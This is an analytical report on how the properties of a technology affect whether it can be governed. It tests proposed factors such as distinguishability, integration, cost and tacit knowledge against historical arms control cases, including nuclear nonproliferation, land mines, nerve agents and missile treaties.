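# Which properties of a technology make it hard to govern: a test on historical cases

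## What counts as a failure to control a technology

Technology governance covers the laws, treaties, export rules, inspections and professional norms through which governments, firms and scientists try to limit the harm a technology can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists attempts ranging from Indian laws against poisoned arrows, more than two thousand years old, to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. Some lasted, but many did not. One family of explanations attributes the failures to the technology itself, because it spread too fast, had too many uses, or took too little skill to make. These explanations all concern governability, which is how far a technology's own features allow people to control its development, spread or use, other things being equal. Governability has become a pressing question for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose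 AI models at a given time, but most of the evidence comes from older technologies.

That evidence is puzzling because most countries have gone without the most powerful weapon ever built, yet the great powers failed to keep a rule about how to sink merchant ships. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many observers expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but there are nine. In 1936, the naval powers reaffirmed the rule that a submarine must warn a merchant ship before attacking it. Germany began to loosen the rule within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1939, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

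### Four aims of control

Whether a case counts as a success depends on what the control was for. Scharre and Lamberth sort controls by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply, and a slight rearrangement of their scheme gives four aims. The first is to prevent acquisition, as the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does by banning production and stockpiles. The second is to allow possession but limit quantity, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did with warships. The third is to restrict only use, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol did when it banned using gas in war but did not ban owning it. The fourth is to slow the spread to new holders. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, restrict their own exports but do not promise to give up missiles themselves.

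Export restrictions of this sort are a form of supply-side control, which limits access by restricting exports, materials, equipment or know-how. Such control is awkward when a technology is dual use, with both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) applications. Tucker (2010) gives the example in *Double-Edged Innovations* of microbial fermenters, which can produce biological agents as well as commercial products, so refusing to sell them also hurts honest buyers. Most agreements also need some verification, a way for the parties to check that the others comply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit chemical plants. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites and other means to verify their first missile treaties. The Washington treaty had no verification clause, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide.

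The same case can succeed on one aim and fail on another. The Geneva Protocol largely kept gas off the battlefields of the Second World War, yet Britain, a party to it, was searching for new nerve agents in the 1950s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the number of nuclear states. It also commits the five nuclear powers it recognises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they have not disarmed.

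A 1980 protocol left land mines legal but required armies to keep them away from civilians or mark the minefields. It failed badly, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty then prohibited anti-personnel mines. Since then states have removed or destroyed over 53 million of them, and 158 states held no stocks by 2016, although the United States, Russia and China never signed and Russian forces have laid mines in Ukraine. The mine itself hardly changed between the two agreements, so its properties cannot by themselves explain why the second did so much better. The agreements differed in what they required of armies in the field.

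### Defining failure

An attempt to control a technology fails if it does not achieve its stated aim within the period examined. Under this definition, stockpiling does not count as a failure of the Geneva Protocol, which never addressed it. However, a control with a modest aim can succeed easily, so any comparison of cases must state each control's aim alongside the verdict.

The period over which a control is judged matters as much. The naval limits held for 14 years, until Japan let them lapse in 1936. They count as a success over those years, but as a failure if the period extends to the outbreak of war in 1939. Nearly every control fails eventually, so a scorer has to fix the period before looking at the outcome.

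A control should not count as a failure just because the forbidden thing still exists somewhere. By that standard, the bans on chemical and biological weapons and almost every other control would be failures, leaving almost no successes to compare them with. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) argues that such regimes matter even when states break them. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, yet only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists cannot admit to working on them. Trager infers that the weapons have probably had much less effect on world affairs than they would have had otherwise. That seems right, but the convention has no inspection system, and weak verification makes a control look better than it is. The Soviet programme ran in secret into the early 1990s, so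 an observer scoring the treaty in 1985 could easily have scored it too high.

Under the other test, a control succeeds once states have signed a treaty. The great powers signed a ban on gas-filled projectiles in 1899 and used gas in the First World War. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, points out that most of the world can ratify a ban while the states that make or use the weapon do not. States also show restraint without a formal agreement, as the two superpowers did during the Cold War when they held back from an arms race in anti-satellite weapons. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that legal status has little or no bearing on whether a control succeeds.

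### What a fair test needs

Testing whether a property such as low cost makes technologies hard to govern requires a measurement of that property from before the outcome was known. Scharre and Lamberth plausibly credit the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the difficulty of building nuclear weapons, but people who expected 25 or 30 nuclear states in 1970 presumably did not think the difficulty would stop so many of them. If a scorer rates the bomb "hard to build" because few countries built it, the rating is based on the outcome, and the correlation is guaranteed. Relying on what contemporaries could have known, such as prices, numbers of producers and technical assessments of the day, guards against this.

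Even honest scores depend partly on judgement. Tucker's project rated 14 emerging biological and chemical technologies as high, medium or low on several parameters. Michael Moodie, reviewing the resulting book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, asked whether an equally expert group would have reached the same ratings in every case.

Cases must also be chosen without regard to how they turned out, and recent writing on AI often fails to do this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) builds on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the "strongest precedents" for binding rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear arms control as its main guide, partly because rival superpowers succeeded in building mechanisms for verification and trust. Failure can also draw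 researchers to a case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds researchers drawing cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to place nuclear technology under international control. Studying successes is reasonable for someone designing an inspection system, but showing which properties separate success from failure requires both kinds of case.

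Scharre and Lamberth include both, but their list, like any list of treaties and bans, covers only technologies that someone tried to control. They note that arms control is the exception and that states mostly compete without it. Some of the missing technologies may have looked so uncontrollable that no government tried. If so, the list over-represents technologies that are easier to control, and it will understate how much the difficult properties matter. Other missing technologies needed no control. Tucker mentions the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method from the early 1980s that copies a stretch of DNA millions of times. It is widely used, and no public report shows a state or terrorist group using it for hostile purposes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, owned a machine for it, apparently for an initiation rite.

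A fair test also separates political failures from those caused by features of the technology. The submarine rule failed largely for physical reasons. A captain who gave warning risked the boat, because a surfaced submarine was fragile enough for a merchant ship to ram, and freighters that carried radio could report its position to warships. By contrast, the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations, and both sides had come to resent that it did not bind China. The two causes often mix. When the United States announced in 2001 that it was leaving the treaty limiting missile defences, it cited the missile threat from North Korea and Iran, a political worry about a technology that had spread.

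Judging whether control failed also requires estimating what would have happened without it. The old forecast of 25 to 30 nuclear states is a rough estimate, but forecasts can be wrong, and a gap between forecast and result may have causes other than a treaty. Trager concedes that nobody can know with much confidence which biological weapons would have been built without the convention. Even the direction of the nuclear regime's effect is disputed. Its critics argue that sharing civilian nuclear technology, the reward for staying unarmed, led some states to seek weapons they otherwise would not have.

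Last, there are few cases and many candidate properties. Suppose ten properties have nothing to do with success, and a coin toss decides whether each is present in each case. Across 14 cases, any one of them has about a 3 percent chance of matching the outcome in 11 or more. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 25 percent, so a property can look like a good predictor by luck alone. More cases would help, but new ones accumulate slowly. It is better to check within each case whether the property defeated the control through the proposed mechanism. Comparing pairs like the two land-mine agreements also helps, because the technology stays nearly constant while the rule changes.

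### Whether technologies have properties of their own

Some scholars would object to this whole exercise because they think technologies have no fixed properties that make them dangerous or hard to govern, since people decide what a technology becomes. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, collects definitions of dual use that reflect this disagreement. The European Commission's definition depends on whether the item itself can serve both civil and military purposes, while other definitions depend on the context and the user.

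The best evidence for the objection is the history of Amiton, an insecticide that became a nerve agent. Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer reconstructed this history from British government files for Tucker's volume. Amiton is an organophosphorus compound. Such compounds block an enzyme that nerves need to reset after each signal, and a large enough dose causes convulsions, then paralysis, and the victim stops breathing. Ranajit Ghosh and J. F. Newman discovered Amiton at Plant Protection Limited, a subsidiary of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), probably in early 1952, while looking for something to kill mites.

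Meanwhile, advisers to Porton Down, the British chemical weapons laboratory, concluded in February 1952 that further variations on the known German nerve agents would yield little. A. E. Childs, an official at the Ministry of Supply, had already asked the chemical manufacturers' association in January 1951 to canvass its members for unusually toxic substances. The association was willing but warned that industry doubted the effort would be worthwhile. Firms submitted little, in part because they feared for their trade secrets. So in spring 1953 the ministry began giving each submitted compound a code number that hid the firm's name from the laboratory. The first compound under the new system, C11, turned out to have the same structure as Amiton. That July an official told ICI that its latest item was now "well within the barbed wire fence". By November an adviser was describing an entirely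 new lead in a field that had seemed exhausted. Porton's chemists moved on to more toxic related compounds, and in 1957 the US Army selected one of them, VX, for large-scale production.

ICI kept selling Amiton to growers as Tetram until about 1958, when it withdrew the product as too poisonous to handle. McLeish and Balmer report that Porton gave Amiton the military code name VG, but the head of Britain's chemical defence establishment denied that it was known as VG in a parliamentary answer printed in Hansard (1994). The same official also denied that Amiton's manufacture at a government plant from 1955 to 1958 had been part of nerve gas research. This second denial concerns a later production contract with ICI, not the earlier transfer to Porton.

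McLeish and Balmer conclude that the weapon was "not preordained", and the files support this. It took officials, letters and a system of secrecy to turn a toxic compound into a weapon. The firms would have thrown such compounds away if left to themselves. When the ministry wrote to firms again in 1957, the pesticide maker Fisons replied that it stopped work on any substance found to be exceptionally toxic to mammals.

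But toxicity did determine what the officials could accomplish. They approached dozens of firms over several years and got few leads, and however determined they were, they could not have made a nerve agent out of a mild pesticide. At least three companies independently discovered the same family of compounds in 1952 and 1953, which suggests that anyone working in the field could have done the chemistry. Tucker separates harm from misuse: the capacity to cause harm is inherent in a technology, whereas misuse depends on the user's intent and on prevailing norms. Governability concerns a similar kind of capacity, which is why its definition includes "other things being equal". The claim worth testing is that, when some people want to misuse a technology and others want to stop them, a particular property changes each side's chances of success.

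The Amiton case shows that a technology's properties can change, so any score for how hard a technology is to obtain needs a date. The British state needed the help of an entire industry to find the first of the new agents. By the late 1950s the secret had reached the Soviet Union and France, and between 1960 and 1972 chemists in seven countries published information on the agents. In the mid-1990s, forty years after the British discovery, the cult Aum Shinrikyo made a descendant of that first compound without an industry's help. It produced small quantities of the agent, VX, for assassinations.

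## The properties that have been proposed

Jonathan Tucker's project, which included the history of Amiton, rated technologies by how dangerous and how governable they were. The results appeared in the 2012 book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*. Other writers have proposed their own lists of properties. Elisa Harris compared nuclear, biological and information technology, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote about AI and synthetic biology. Two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, studied weapons bans. The lists overlap a good deal, but the writers disagree about some important cases. Harris considers nuclear technology the easiest of her three to govern, while Watts thinks nuclear weapons have resisted regulation perhaps more than any other weapon.

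### Tucker's scorecard

Tucker's scheme has nine parameters. Four concern the risk of misuse: how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm misuse could do, and how soon it could happen. The other five concern governability. Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association lists them as the technology's maturity, the number of scientific disciplines it combines, whether it consists more of hardware or of intangible information (its embodiment), its rate of advance, and how far it has spread internationally.

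Tucker's 2010 comparison of nuclear materials with pathogens helps explain the choice. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are man-made, cost a lot to produce, have few civilian uses and emit radiation that detectors can pick up at a distance. Bacteria and viruses occur in nature, have many legitimate uses and cannot be detected at a distance. They also multiply, so a laboratory cannot account for them by quantity. Methods of enriching uranium had hardly changed in decades, whereas many areas of biotechnology were advancing exponentially.

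Of the project's 14 technologies, only chemical microprocessing devices scored high on both risk and governability. These miniature reactors guide fine streams of chemicals into tiny chambers, and manufacturers like them because they control reactions closely and produce little waste. In the final chapter, Tucker and Kirk Bansak recommended that policymakers deal with these devices first. Five technologies came next, with a mix of high and medium scores: the synthesis of viral genomes, combinatorial chemistry (making and screening very many compounds at once), psychoactive drugs, protein engineering, and the synthesis of peptides that regulate the body. The other eight, including gene-silencing by RNA interference and magnetic stimulation of the brain, ranked lower.

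Microprocessing devices received the highest governability score, but Sprinkle (2013), in a review of *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, points out that they could make a useful quantity of a chemical weapon in a very small space, and that remote sensors would detect nothing resembling a chemical plant. The high score makes sense if control means regulating the firms that sell the hardware, but much less sense if it means checking whether a foreign government is keeping a promise. Tucker's comparison of uranium with microbes included detection at a distance, but none of the five parameters measures it.

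Moodie's question whether another panel would have reached the same ratings matters because Tucker and Bansak proposed a new office, perhaps attached to the White House, that would use the framework to set priorities. A different panel could therefore have sent money and rules towards different technologies. Moodie also objected that the framework presumes somebody wants to misuse each technology. Tucker left intent out because rating it would mean guessing at motives on poor evidence, especially for terrorists. Moodie accepted that intent is hard to judge, even for intelligence agencies, but thought a risk assessment had to attempt it, since the book's own history of Amiton shows how much deliberate effort misuse can take. That is a good objection to the risk scores, but it has less force against the governability scores, because the difficulty of controlling a technology only matters once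 somebody wants it.

Moodie's most practical complaint was that the scores are little help in choosing a remedy. Tucker wanted packages of binding law, professional guidelines and informal measures, but the book gives almost no advice on how to assemble them. It does say that formal regulation is more likely to be worthwhile when governability is high. Moodie agreed but did not think this would help a policymaker much.

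Two of the parameters, maturity and embodiment, are also hard to apply. A mature technology may be easier to govern because regulators finally understand it, or harder because they have reached it too late. Tucker held that uncertainty about misuse is greatest while a technology is young, and Moodie replied that this is also when governance could do the most good, a dilemma that David Collingridge had described in 1980. On embodiment, Sprinkle reports that Alexander Kelle, who wrote the project's chapter on synthetic biology, objected that DNA is a physical substance that also encodes information, so it belongs in both categories.

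### Harris's continuum

In *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of a 2016 volume on dual-use technologies, Harris compares whole fields of technology, starting from a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. The study ranked nuclear, biological and cyber weapons by how much governments could do to prevent their spread, from most to least. Harris argues that governance in general follows the same order, and explains the order by the characteristics of each field. Harris bases most of the argument on the comparisons below, which use figures from 2016.

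| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| Making a weapon | Weapons-grade material is difficult and costly to produce | Dangerous pathogens are increasingly cheap to make, but hard to turn into weapons and spread | Many cyber weapons are very cheap and easy; the most advanced are not |
| Items to control | A short list of materials, reactors, and enrichment and reprocessing equipment | More than 125 pathogens and toxins, and nine categories of equipment | No special materials or facilities |
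| Holders | 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants; fewer than 10 supplier countries | Laboratories and firms in many countries | Anyone with a computer |
| Civilian uses | Few, mainly energy and research | Many | Unlimited |
| Possible harm | Mass death and destruction | Mass death | Mostly economic damage; deaths only indirectly |

Harris's explanation is that nuclear technology depends on few important materials and suppliers, and that governments run or closely supervise most of it. Cyber weapons have no chokepoint (a scarce input or supplier that everyone who wants the technology must go through). Nuclear weapons also provide a small check on this explanation. Work with nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can detect, but work on a bomb's other components does not, so it is hard to monitor, as Harris notes.

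The comparison's weakness is that nearly all six characteristics change together across the three fields. Nuclear technology has fewer holders than information technology, but it also costs more, has fewer civilian uses and kills more people. With more characteristics than fields, nobody can tell which characteristics affect how hard a technology is to govern, or whether some only accompany the others.

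Harris also lists 27 kinds of governance measure and marks which exist in each field. Biology has 25, nuclear technology has 22 (one of them only partial), and information technology has 5. By that count biology is the most governed of the three, although Harris places it in the middle. The entries are only illustrations, however, and some matter more than others. For example, biology lacks international oversight of civilian work, which inspectors provide for nuclear technology and which probably matters more than several codes of conduct.

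Technical features also only partly explain why biology lacks inspections. American biotechnology and drug companies opposed on-site inspections during the failed talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Harris lists other nontechnical obstacles, including reactor exporters who resisted tighter sales conditions and developing countries that saw some controls as a way to deny them technology. Harris also thinks governments accept limits on themselves only when the stakes are high enough, and that cyber weapons have remained uncontrolled partly because cyberattacks had not killed anyone.

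### Suleyman's four features

Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023, with Michael Bhaskar) that four features make AI and synthetic biology hard to contain. Asymmetry means a few people can do damage that once required an army or a large industry. Hyper-evolution means the technology improves through very fast cycles of trial and revision. Omni-use means one technology serves an enormous range of purposes. Autonomy means the technology needs less and less human direction. In a review of the book, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) write that falling cost magnifies all four.

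Suleyman also makes a historical claim, that containment has almost always failed, and the book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible". The claim depends heavily on the definition of containment. In an excerpt introduced by Rowe (2025) in *From the Page*, Suleyman defines it as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. By that definition, almost every control in history would count as a failure, including many that achieved their purpose.

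Several examples in the excerpt involve inventors and firms that failed to foresee the effects of their products, rather than anyone trying to control a technology and failing. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified that most people wanted music. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives only for mining and railways, and refrigerator makers did not mean to damage the ozone layer. When governments later tried to control the chemicals that destroy ozone, they largely succeeded.

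Reviewers have mostly criticized other parts of the book. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave* (2024), write that historians of technology would find its picture of successive waves simplistic, and they call many of its proposals naive. One of these is an Apollo programme for AI safety. Mitcham and Fuchs think AI safety is less like putting a man on the moon than like lifting people out of poverty, a contrast they take from the economist Richard Nelson. Khooshabeh and Underwood accept Suleyman's diagnosis but reject his reliance on nation-states, because no single state could contain advances that almost anyone can use. None of these reviewers asks whether older technologies with the four features escaped control more often than technologies without them. Suleyman's reasoning is plausible, but he chose the features to describe two technologies whose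 outcome nobody yet knows.

### Lists drawn from weapons bans

Watts and Crootof started from past attempts at control and looked for what the successful ones had in common. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) lists six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

Effectiveness may be the most important property. States rarely give up a weapon that can win wars or reach an enemy who was previously safe. In 1899 they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the 1907 renewal, and the ban did little to restrain bombing in later wars. Deployment matters because armies resist losing weapons they already use. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them, while campaigns against land mines and cluster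 bombs began around 1970 and took decades. Medical compatibility is whether army surgeons can treat the wounds a weapon causes. States readily banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, but ordinary bullets and shrapnel have stayed legal.

A disruptive weapon threatens those who hold power under the existing technology. They often try to ban it and nearly always fail, as the medieval church did with the crossbow and Britain with the submarine. Notoriety, or public disgust, makes a weapon easier to control, and campaigners can increase it. The evidence on novelty is mixed.

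Crootof (2015) considers nine kinds of weapon and warfare and counts a ban as successful only if states both enacted it and limited their use of the weapon. Eight factors seem to help:

- the weapon causes needless suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- it is not very effective;
- other means can achieve the same military objective;
- the ban is clear and narrow;
- earlier rules already cover the weapon or something similar;
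- the public and campaign groups are concerned;
- enough states, including the ones that matter, are committed.

Most of the failed bans covered a weapon that was extremely effective and had no substitute at the time. The ban on blinding lasers avoided both problems. It lets armies use lasers that dazzle temporarily, and it does not cover blindness that other lasers cause by accident.

The last factor on the list, state commitment, is nearly circular. Crootof calls it the best indicator of a ban's success but also says that no ban can exist without it, so it cannot help predict which bans will succeed.

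Later that year, Crootof, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merged the two lists into twelve conditions. One of these, whether others can identify violations, had previously counted only as part of having a clear rule. Crootof found that just one of the twelve, an active public campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also concluded that states were unlikely to agree to meaningful regulation soon, largely because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be, although in his earlier article he had said that doubtful effectiveness made a weapon easier to regulate.

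### Where the lists disagree

Scharre and Lamberth note that Watts and Crootof both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor but disagree about which weapons are effective. Watts writes that chemical weapons never offered enough military advantage to count as effective, so the ban on them confirms the rule. Crootof writes that they proved useful in many situations, so the ban is an exception. Scharre and Lamberth side with Crootof because the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Ratings of effectiveness can therefore depend on the outcome, as can a rating of the bomb as hard to build.

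The sources also disagree about whether novelty makes a weapon easier or harder to ban. Watts suggests that weapons with no familiar predecessor are easier to suppress because soldiers distrust them. In Crootof's merged list, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is not novel, because states then understand what they are giving up. Blinding lasers can support either view. Watts includes them among new weapons that states were at first reluctant to regulate, but Crootof calls the resulting treaty by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon.

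The disagreement about nuclear weapons is easier to resolve, because Harris and Watts are concerned with different aims of control. Harris is mainly concerned with stopping new holders, which the scarcity of the materials makes easier. Watts is concerned with whether the countries that have the bomb will accept rules on using it, and its power makes them unwilling. Scharre and Lamberth make a related distinction between whether a control is desirable and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible it seems. Feasibility depends on whether states can draw a clear line, obey it and check on one another, and on how many of them have to agree. The properties that Tucker and Harris discuss mostly affect feasibility, while those that Watts and Crootof discuss mostly affect desirability.

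Many of the items concern politics or drafting rather than the technology. Notoriety, public concern, earlier treaties and state commitment are political, and the scope of a ban is up to its drafters. Watts concedes that political, cultural and religious factors may outweigh anything about the weapon itself. Other items involve both drafting and the technology. For example, diplomats can word a rule clearly, but it will work only if outsiders can tell a permitted object or activity from a forbidden one, which depends partly on the technology.

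None of the lists has had a proper test. Watts and Crootof found their factors in the same cases they use to illustrate them, and cases that don't fit tend to lead to changes in the theory. Poison, for instance, disrupted political life through assassination, so by Watts's theory states should have resisted a ban. They accepted one, and Watts suggests that poison was perhaps not disruptive in a military sense. Harris likewise explains three outcomes that were already known. By contrast, specialists in Tucker's project rated emerging technologies before their outcomes were known, so later researchers could compare the ratings with what happened.

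### Eight candidates to test

Removing the political items and merging overlapping ones leaves eight properties that an observer could, in principle, assess before knowing whether a control succeeded.

| Property | Meaning | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability, with integration | How easily an outside observer can tell permitted from forbidden uses, and how widely the armed forces and civilian economy use the technology | Crootof (identifiable violations), Harris (civilian uses), Watts (deployment), Suleyman (omni-use) |
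| Embodiment | Whether the technology consists mainly of physical things or of information that people can copy | Tucker, Harris |
| Tacit knowledge | Skill that people learn by practice and personal contact and that written instructions do not convey | Tucker, as part of ease of misuse |
| Cost decline | How quickly the technology becomes cheaper to make or use | Suleyman, Harris |
| Diffusion speed | How short the diffusion lag is, meaning the time between a technology's first use and its use by a given later adopter | Tucker (international diffusion), Harris (number of holders) |
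| Rate of advance | How quickly performance and methods change | Tucker, Suleyman |
| Autonomy | The capacity of a device, organism or program to act or spread without a human directing each step | Suleyman |
| Value, with substitutes | How much users gain from the technology, and whether something else would serve them as well | Crootof, Watts |

Tacit knowledge should make control easier, because a thief or a foreign buyer who has only the instructions cannot do much with them. Tucker's specialists considered it when they rated how easily someone could misuse a technology, but did not count it towards governability. Sprinkle reports that Tucker acknowledged a debate about how much tacit knowledge mattered.

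The table leaves out three of the technical items. Maturity can make a technology easier or harder to control, and much of it depends on the date of the assessment. The number of disciplines a technology combines appears only in Tucker's scheme and has no obvious unit, since a scorer could count biochemistry as one field or two. Asymmetry, meaning how much harm a few people could do, is mainly a reason to want control. It makes control harder when those few can also afford the technology and learn to use it, but cost and tacit knowledge already cover that.

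## Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

Dual use alone cannot explain why control of a technology fails, because almost everything an army uses has a civilian relative. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian use, including warships, aircraft and rockets. They think two narrower properties matter, integration and distinguishability, and they use the second term only for telling military uses from civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, outsiders need to see more before they can trust a promise, and when integration is high, whatever they see reveals more secrets. When a technology has both problems, almost no agreement is acceptable to both sides.

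### Why inspections can reveal too much

The theory builds on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), which argues that states rarely allow arms inspections because a rival would learn too much from them. Two rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money by agreeing not to arm, and the usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect, but an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

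Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each round, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices the attempt with probability τ. The first state will keep its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is what the two sides save by having a deal instead of a war or an arms race, which the cheater stands to lose. *G* is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one that its rival had caught and punished. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because the consequences come a round later. The bracket on the left is the chance that cheating ends the deal, either because the arming succeeds and becomes public or the other side catches a failed attempt.

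Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100, a war would destroy 10 of it, and an attempt to arm uses resources worth 1 and succeeds one time in ten. If success would gain the cheater 50, the deal holds only if monitoring catches about a third of failed attempts. If success would gain 80, monitoring must catch about two thirds.

The inequality therefore sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because openness improves the watching state's prospects in a war, and beyond some point that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat.

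Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had little left to hide, but it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore reassured no one, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to watch Germany. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without agreed inspections.

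### Two properties and four zones

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies worsen this trade-off between transparency and security. They score each technology high or low on the two properties based on six attributes.

| Property | Attribute | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Physical characteristics | Small, or identical to the civilian version | Large or visibly different |
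| Distinguishability | Development | Military and civilian paths overlap | Paths diverge |
| Distinguishability | Deployment | Similar patterns | Distinct patterns |
| Distinguishability | Conversion to military use | Fast | Slow |
| Integration | Range of uses | Few and isolated | Many and widespread |
| Integration | Cost of each additional unit | Higher | Lower |

Integration has separate scores for military and civilian use, because a technology can be common in one and rare in the other. Armies everywhere use artillery, for example, but its main civilian use is triggering avalanches safely. Including cost makes it slightly harder to compare properties, because low cost could itself explain why a technology is hard to govern.

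Integration makes inspections riskier. Other weapons may use the same technology or be kept on the same base. Factories that make the technology may hold trade secrets, and they also show how quickly a country could expand production in a war. An inspector who enters a shipyard to measure battleships will see whatever else is under construction there, while an inspector in a uranium enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks.

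Combining the two properties gives four zones. Vaynman and Volpe test their expectations on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. They divide five of these into an earlier and a later period because the scores changed, giving 29 episodes. The last column below is this report's own count, based on their results, of the episodes in which states reached some agreement.

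| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | Few obstacles | 2 of 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High, or high in one realm | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections | 16 of 16 |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low, except for chemicals (high in civilian use) | Narrow agreements with intrusive inspections | 3 of 6 |
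| Dead zone | Low | High, except for biology (low in military use) | Almost no agreements | 1 of 5 |

Some agreement followed in all 18 distinguishable episodes, although victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated powers. It followed in only 4 of the 11 indistinguishable ones. If distinguishability were irrelevant, all seven episodes without an agreement would fall among those 11 by chance about once in 4,700 times. The pattern is strong, but that figure exaggerates the evidence because the episodes are not independent. For instance, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe counts towards both aircraft and armoured vehicles.

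Integration alone shows no such pattern. Agreements followed in 18 of the 22 episodes with high or mixed integration and in 4 of the 7 with low integration. Breadth of use alone did not predict failure, contrary to what Suleyman's "omni-use" would suggest. Vaynman and Volpe expect integration to prevent agreement only when outsiders also cannot tell the uses apart, but they have little data on this. The comparison is between 1 agreement in 5 episodes and 3 in 6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time.

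However, states do not always comply with the agreements they sign. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Several of the agreements in the count failed in this way. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having railway guns, but it experimented with them in secret. The count also records conventional explosives as a single episode with an agreement, although that episode includes both the 1980 land mine agreement and the much more successful 1997 ban. The data therefore show where states reached agreements, but are much weaker evidence of whether those agreements worked.

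### Missiles and satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed that the superpowers freeze their ballistic missile forces. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites, but intelligence analysts had noted in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launching facilities. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both programmes. They asked for notice of every space launch, observers present before it, and a stated plan for each booster, so that nobody could stockpile space rockets and later fit them with warheads. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

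By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had diverged. Missiles sat in hardened underground silos and, later, on mobile launchers. Space rockets had grown larger, still ran on liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites with extensive equipment. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the agreements of the 1970s limited missiles but relied on each side's own intelligence to verify compliance.

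Coe and Vaynman had explained this success differently, arguing that each side had become better able to watch the other without help. Vaynman later replied, with Volpe, that American analysts in 1971 told missiles from space rockets by their design and facilities, and that this had little to do with better satellites. The two explanations are probably less opposed than this suggests, because the visible difference between a silo and a launch pad helps only an observer who can see the silo. The rockets and the satellites changed in the same years, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

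Politics had changed too. The Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in strategic forces, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both sides a reason to reduce the risk of war. States also negotiate to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued the 1972 treaty on missile defences partly to promote disarmament, partly to increase stability and partly to gain an advantage.

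A detail in the online appendix to Vaynman and Volpe fits their theory badly. There are signs that the Americans would not have carried out their own freeze. Officials worried that inspections might reveal the characteristics of American warheads and of the devices that helped them get past defences, and they privately decided that inspecting the relevant plants was not in the national interest. Yet Vaynman and Volpe score the missiles of that period as low in integration, so by their theory inspections should have been tolerable. Evidently, inspections can expose secrets that a weapon's owner will not share, even when the weapon has very few uses.

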